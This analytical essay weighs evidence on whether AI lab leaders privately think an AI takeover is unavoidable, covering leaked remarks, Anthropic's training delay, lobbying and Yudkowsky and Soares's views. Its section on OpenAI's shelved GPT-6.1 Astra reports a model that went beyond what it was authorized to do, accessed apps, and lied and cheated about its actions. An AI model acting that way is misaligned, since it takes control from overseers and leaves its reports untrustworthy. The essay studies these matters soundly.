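The table shows what each item suggests and how many people, including any journalists, passed it on before it reached the public.

| Evidence | People who passed it on | More fear in private than in public? | Too late to avert a takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, 2015 | None | No | No, only that someone will build AI |
| Brockman's email on safety, 2018 | None | No | Points the other way |
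| Coxon's post | One | Yes | No |
| Marks's remark on seniority | One | Somewhat | No |
| Employee's message to Lovely | Two | No, about the same | No |
| Curi on the "day after" | At least two | Somewhat | Points the other way |
| Mills on unreleased models | At least two | Staff yes, executives perhaps less | Points the other way |
| Harris's friend on determinism | Two | More resignation than fear | Yes, weakly |
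| Harris's co-founder | One or more | No, mostly indifference | Points the other way |
| Page's quarrel with Musk | At least one | No | Expected and accepted, not unavoidable |

On the whole, the evidence supports the view that many senior people, especially at Anthropic, have been more afraid than they sounded. There is much less evidence that they think it is too late. Only the friend's summary clearly attributes that belief to people at the top, and that account became less reliable each time it was passed on before reaching the public.

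Retelling weakens evidence more than people tend to expect. In the earlier worked example, a dated private message saying that nothing could be done had a likelihood ratio of 40. If the same remark is instead reported by a friend, who one time in ten turns a milder remark such as "I can't stop this" into "nothing can stop this", the ratio falls to less than 3, because most of the people reported to have said it never did.

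The evidence is also a biased sample, because people are unlikely to resign publicly over a boss who seems unworried, and reporters are unlikely to write about one. If the ten gloomiest of a thousand private conversations leaked, the public would hear only gloomy ones. Some of the leaks may also come from the same people. Axios said in September that it had been talking to dozens of insiders for months, and its later reports may rely on many of them, but readers can't tell how many because the sources are unnamed. Parekh and Herbst then discussed those reports in newsletters, which adds no new evidence.

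No named witness claims to have heard the head of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind say that nothing can be done. This is mild evidence against the suspicion that these leaders privately think it is too late, because a bias towards gloomy leaks should have made such a remark more likely to come out. Many frightening remarks did come out, some of them from people who had just left or who plainly disliked what the companies were doing. An unnamed chief executive told Russell privately that governments could end the race.

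## What the developers' actions show

AI developers' actions may not reveal whether they privately believe a takeover is unavoidable. A company head who believes it is might build AI as fast as she can because she has nothing to lose. A rival who thinks people can still prevent a takeover might build just as fast so that somebody careless doesn't build it first. Both might also pay for safety research, which makes today's models easier to sell.

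An outsider couldn't tell from either choice which leader was resigned to a takeover. The most informative acts are sacrifices that are worthwhile only if a takeover can still be averted, since a leader who thought it was too late would consider them a waste of money.

| Act | Resigned leader | Hopeful leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races to build stronger AI | Likely | Likely |
| Funds research that makes models better behaved | Likely | Likely |
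| Funds ways to stop AI far stronger than today's | Unlikely | Likely |
| Gives up part of a lead for no commercial gain | Unlikely | Possible |
| Helps to pass a law that would slow the company down | Unlikely | Possible |
| Fights such a law | Likely | Possible |
| Stores food and gas masks | Possible | Possible |

Safety research appears twice because it can serve different ends. Musk expects AI to escape human control but hopes to give it good values first. A leader who shared that view would fund work on an AI's character, but would have less reason to fund work on shutting an AI down, because she would expect it to fail.

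### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its *weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

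He called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The benefit to everyone else looks much smaller. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modeled the delay and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of two to three days later. Lifland thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research, so the model it trains in January can presumably use what its researchers learn in the meantime.

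One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, doubted that even Anthropic had lost much and asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". The reader suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of their training anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a trick like that.

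Protecting the weights also makes commercial sense, since they are among Anthropic's most valuable assets. The company's shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), but rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day. One day's trading can have many causes, but the rise doesn't suggest that shareholders expected severe harm to the business.

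Anthropic's reassignment of staff is better evidence. It had already moved dozens of technical people from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, were following. Those people can't make the next model more capable while they are making it safer, and their colleagues would notice if only their job titles had changed. Still, some of this work should earn money, because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it builds better filters against misuse.

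#### Fourteen days

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The pause is meant as a first step to slow recursive self-improvement. He called it an experiment, and he recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times took the difference between the two periods as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

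Two sets of forecasts estimate how much such a wait would delay three milestones if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
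| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The automation figures are Lifland's medians, which he stresses are very uncertain. The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the two sets of forecasts aren't independent. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait achieves so little because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

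Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and none of these waits would provide that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström, who wants the car to stop, first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but changed that to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

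A leader who thought it was too late could have gotten most of the good publicity by publishing an essay, without reassigning more than 100 people. But the sacrifices are modest, so they should change a reader's estimate only modestly. For example, if a hopeful leader would be twice as likely as one without hope to do everything Anthropic did, a reader who began with a 5% suspicion that Amodei thinks it is too late should lower it to about 2.6%.

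### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the release in September. People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

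OpenAI lost the sales of a finished model and whatever it had spent on training it, but it still had other models to sell. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other models, Sol and Luna, the week before. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks for an improvement.

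A cynic would call this ordinary quality control. No business wants an agent that goes where it shouldn't and then lies about it, and OpenAI had strong reason to avoid another incident after the Hugging Face break-in. The news also came out the day before the company signed the White House accord.

Jackson (2026) was more generous in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. He thought the decision suggested that OpenAI takes its duty to limit harm seriously, and that it added weight to earlier decisions to pause work on models over similar concerns. He also argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make such a choice.

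Those earlier pauses are probably better evidence than the canceled release, because a company that stops developing a model falls behind in the race, whereas it can cancel a release and still use the model internally. But even a leader who believed it was too late to avert a takeover would want to avoid a scandal next month, so neither decision is strong evidence of what OpenAI's leaders expect in ten years.

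### Auditors for six companies

On December 3 the administration set deadlines for some commitments in the September 29 White House accord, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

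The fees will be trivial for companies of this size. The larger risk is that outsiders may find something embarrassing, but even that can benefit the company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Shareholders could welcome that finding even though it would alarm anyone worried about recursive self-improvement.

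A cynic would add that the commitments are voluntary, that the companies will hire their auditors before the standards exist, and that signing pleased the president and might help to prevent a stricter law. A simpler reason not to read much into the signatures is that the six companies' heads have said very different things about the danger. A belief that only some of them hold can't explain why all six signed.

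Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators is slightly more informative, because Amodei committed to it more than two weeks before the accord, without waiting for his rivals. He would have had less reason to admit evaluators if he thought nobody could act on their warnings.

### Building as usual

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on a Thursday in early September. That Sunday, Jakub Pachocki published his warning that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The same day, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern", a step towards the AI-driven research that worried him. On Tuesday, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

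Similarly, on November 29, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, and a day later Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked Congress to limit the speed of self-improvement. Constantin noted that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

Each company expects to fall behind its competitors if it stops alone, so a leader who believes a takeover can still be averted has as much reason to keep building as one who believes it is too late.

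### Lobbying

Laws also bind a developer's rivals, so competition, the usual excuse for racing, is not a reason to oppose them. A leader who wants to slow down but can't do it alone should welcome a law that slows everyone.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm, though it said it wasn't certain. Elon Musk said California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it that September.

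Altman promised Musk in 2015 that the new lab would "aggressively support all regulation", but OpenAI opposed the bill. A leader who believed it was too late to avert a takeover would oppose such a bill, because it would cost money and prevent nothing. So would a leader who wasn't worried, or one who thought the bill was badly written, and these explanations are more common in business than despair.

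The pattern in 2024 doesn't fit the suspicion well either. Musk, who comes closest to saying publicly that it is too late, supported the bill, while companies whose leaders call the danger manageable opposed it. (Musk was also behind in the race, and a law that burdened the leaders might have suited him.)

The dispute over later bills has been about whether audits should be compulsory. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who accused technology companies of saying one thing and lobbying for another, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI had accepted audits at the White House, but those were voluntary, so it could withdraw from them. If Bores is right, it fought against compulsory ones in the states. This makes OpenAI's calls for regulation look less sincere, but a company can oppose mandatory audits without believing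 that it is too late to avert an AI takeover.

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than it needed to. In his November essay, Amodei proposed letting the government block the training or release of a dangerous model. He opposed a federal law that would stop states from going further, and argued that complying with regulations shouldn't protect AI companies from lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who criticized much of the essay, strongly agreed with him about the states and the lawsuits.

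These are only statements until Congress votes. Large companies also sometimes favor regulation because they can afford the lawyers and smaller rivals can't. But a company with that motive would normally want one mild federal law that overrides state laws, and Amodei asked for nearly the opposite. A leader who believed it was too late would gain very little by inviting fifty states to regulate her company, so his position on state laws is some evidence that he thinks government can still make a difference.

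Amodei still opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Both men think action would help, but they disagree about which action to take.

### Guns, gold and a bunker

Some people try to infer the leaders' real beliefs from how they prepare for disaster. In a 2016 New Yorker profile, Tad Friend reported that Altman kept guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks, and had a patch of land in Big Sur that he could fly to.

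The source is good, because Altman described the supplies himself. But when he explained what they were for, he talked first about an engineered virus, and then about an AI attack and about nations fighting over scarce resources with nuclear weapons. Antibiotics and gas masks might be useful in a pandemic or a war, but they would do little against a superintelligence that was trying to kill him. Altman himself said at a Wall Street Journal event in 2023 that none of it would help if advanced AI went wrong.

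*Empire of AI* (2025), by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that in the summer of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began a sentence to a group of researchers with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them asked what bunker he meant. He replied that they would definitely build one before releasing human-level AI, and that using it would be optional. Hao heard this from a researcher who was present.

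In Hao's account, Sutskever wanted a bunker because governments would desperately want such a powerful technology, and the scientists who built it would need protection from people rather than from an AI takeover. He may also have been half joking. He has since left OpenAI to found a company called Safe Superintelligence, which suggests he thinks superintelligence can be made safe.

Emergency supplies are weak evidence in any case, because people may buy them as insurance against disasters they think unlikely. Someone with a billion dollars might think it worth spending a million, a thousandth of their fortune, on a refuge that would save their life in a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. Such preparations are also fashionable. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance", such as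 a hideaway abroad. If he was right, having a refuge hardly distinguishes Altman from other billionaires, whatever they think about AI.

### Why race while warning?

Amodei justifies building AI by arguing that if Anthropic didn't, humanity would either miss out on its benefits or leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers. He also thinks a careful company at the front of the field can lead the others to improve. He calls this a "race to the top" and insists that it doesn't mean building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

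Amodei gives recruitment as an example. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

The outside evaluators might be an example of this. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting them, and later that month the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Amodei's theory predicts this order of events, though the government may have had its own reasons.

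Mowshowitz objects that a leading company also pulls its rivals towards superintelligence. Amodei admits there is "a real tension", because being ahead makes the race to the top work better but also accelerates the field.

Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, used numbers to argue for racing. In his example, a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if the company builds it and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the company has a one in three chance of winning, taking part raises humanity's chances from 60% to about 67%, so stopping alone looks worse than competing.

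The argument fails if a company's presence makes its rivals hurry so much that the risk rises by more than about seven percentage points, whoever wins. In that case, the company should stay out. Another problem is that every company can believe the argument applies to itself. If three rivals each think they would be the safest winner, at least two are wrong.

Developers who believe this argument trust their own caution and fear that someone worse would win. They must think the outcome is still open, which is hard to reconcile with a secret belief that a bad ending is inevitable. They could more easily believe that AI will take over whatever anyone does, since whoever builds it might still influence how it treats people.

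#### What Yudkowsky and Soares think is going on

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, attributes the AI race mostly to causes other than secret despair among the companies' leaders. Yudkowsky and Soares might seem the most likely people to allege such despair, because they think superintelligence would kill everyone and say they spoke to many of the founders before those founders started their companies.

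They take the cynical explanation seriously, but they think it is overdone and put more weight on ordinary human failings. The cynical explanation is that an engineer who thinks OpenAI or Google will destroy the world with or without her may decide that she might as well take the salary. They add that some people at AI companies openly say this.

One explanation is that people get used to risk. Structural engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure in a bridge over fifty years. Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of a catastrophe for civilization is at least 10,000 times that, and Yudkowsky and Soares are struck by how calmly he gives it. They compare AI researchers to anesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted between 1 and 10 deaths in every 10,000 cases. The anesthetists had stopped being shocked by the death rate, though they hadn't concluded that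 those patients were beyond saving, and a simple set of monitoring standards later cut the rate about a hundredfold.

Another possible explanation is optimism. Founders tend to overrate their chances, and the people who took the danger most seriously in 2015 didn't found AI companies, so the industry's leaders come from those who had persuaded themselves that things would be fine. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that "20 percent" is often just what people say when they can't deny a risk but don't want to worry anybody.

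They also suspect that some leaders don't deeply believe their own warnings. In their view, what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can all differ. Their example is Altman's 2015 remark that AI would most likely end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They find no grief or horror in it, and doubt that he was really imagining his friends dead. If they are right, Altman was privately less convinced of the danger than his remark suggested.

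Yudkowsky and Soares present all this as a guess. They also oppose the developers, so they may find it easier to believe that the developers are foolish than that they have a good argument. They say the fear of China was a later excuse, because it wasn't the reason people gave when OpenAI began. Altman's reason in 2015 was Google, but someone who sincerely feared Google then could later sincerely fear China more.

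#### Ambition, replacement and fatalism

Ambition explains why a leader would race to build AI, whether or not they believe a takeover can still be averted. Greg Brockman's diary shows that he thought about how to make a billion dollars, and most people who want to be rich or famous don't first estimate the odds of an AI takeover.

Some people race to build AI because they don't mind if it replaces humanity. Larry Page reportedly felt this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the kind of training that rewards an AI for success. Sutton imagined AI taking over and killing everyone, asked whether that would be "so bad", and called it arrogant to think that humans should last forever. Someone with this view could race without believing that a takeover is unavoidable, because they wouldn't want to avoid one. They might hide how little they mind, but that is different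 from hiding a belief that it's too late to avert a takeover.

The remaining explanation is fatalism. In June 2025 Musk said he had been dragging his feet on AI and robots because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real. He then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. This reasoning requires only the belief that he couldn't stop AI by himself. He would have had the same reason to join in if he thought governments could stop everyone but wouldn't. His reasoning therefore doesn't show that he thinks nobody, including governments, could prevent a takeover, which is the belief people suspect the leaders of hiding.
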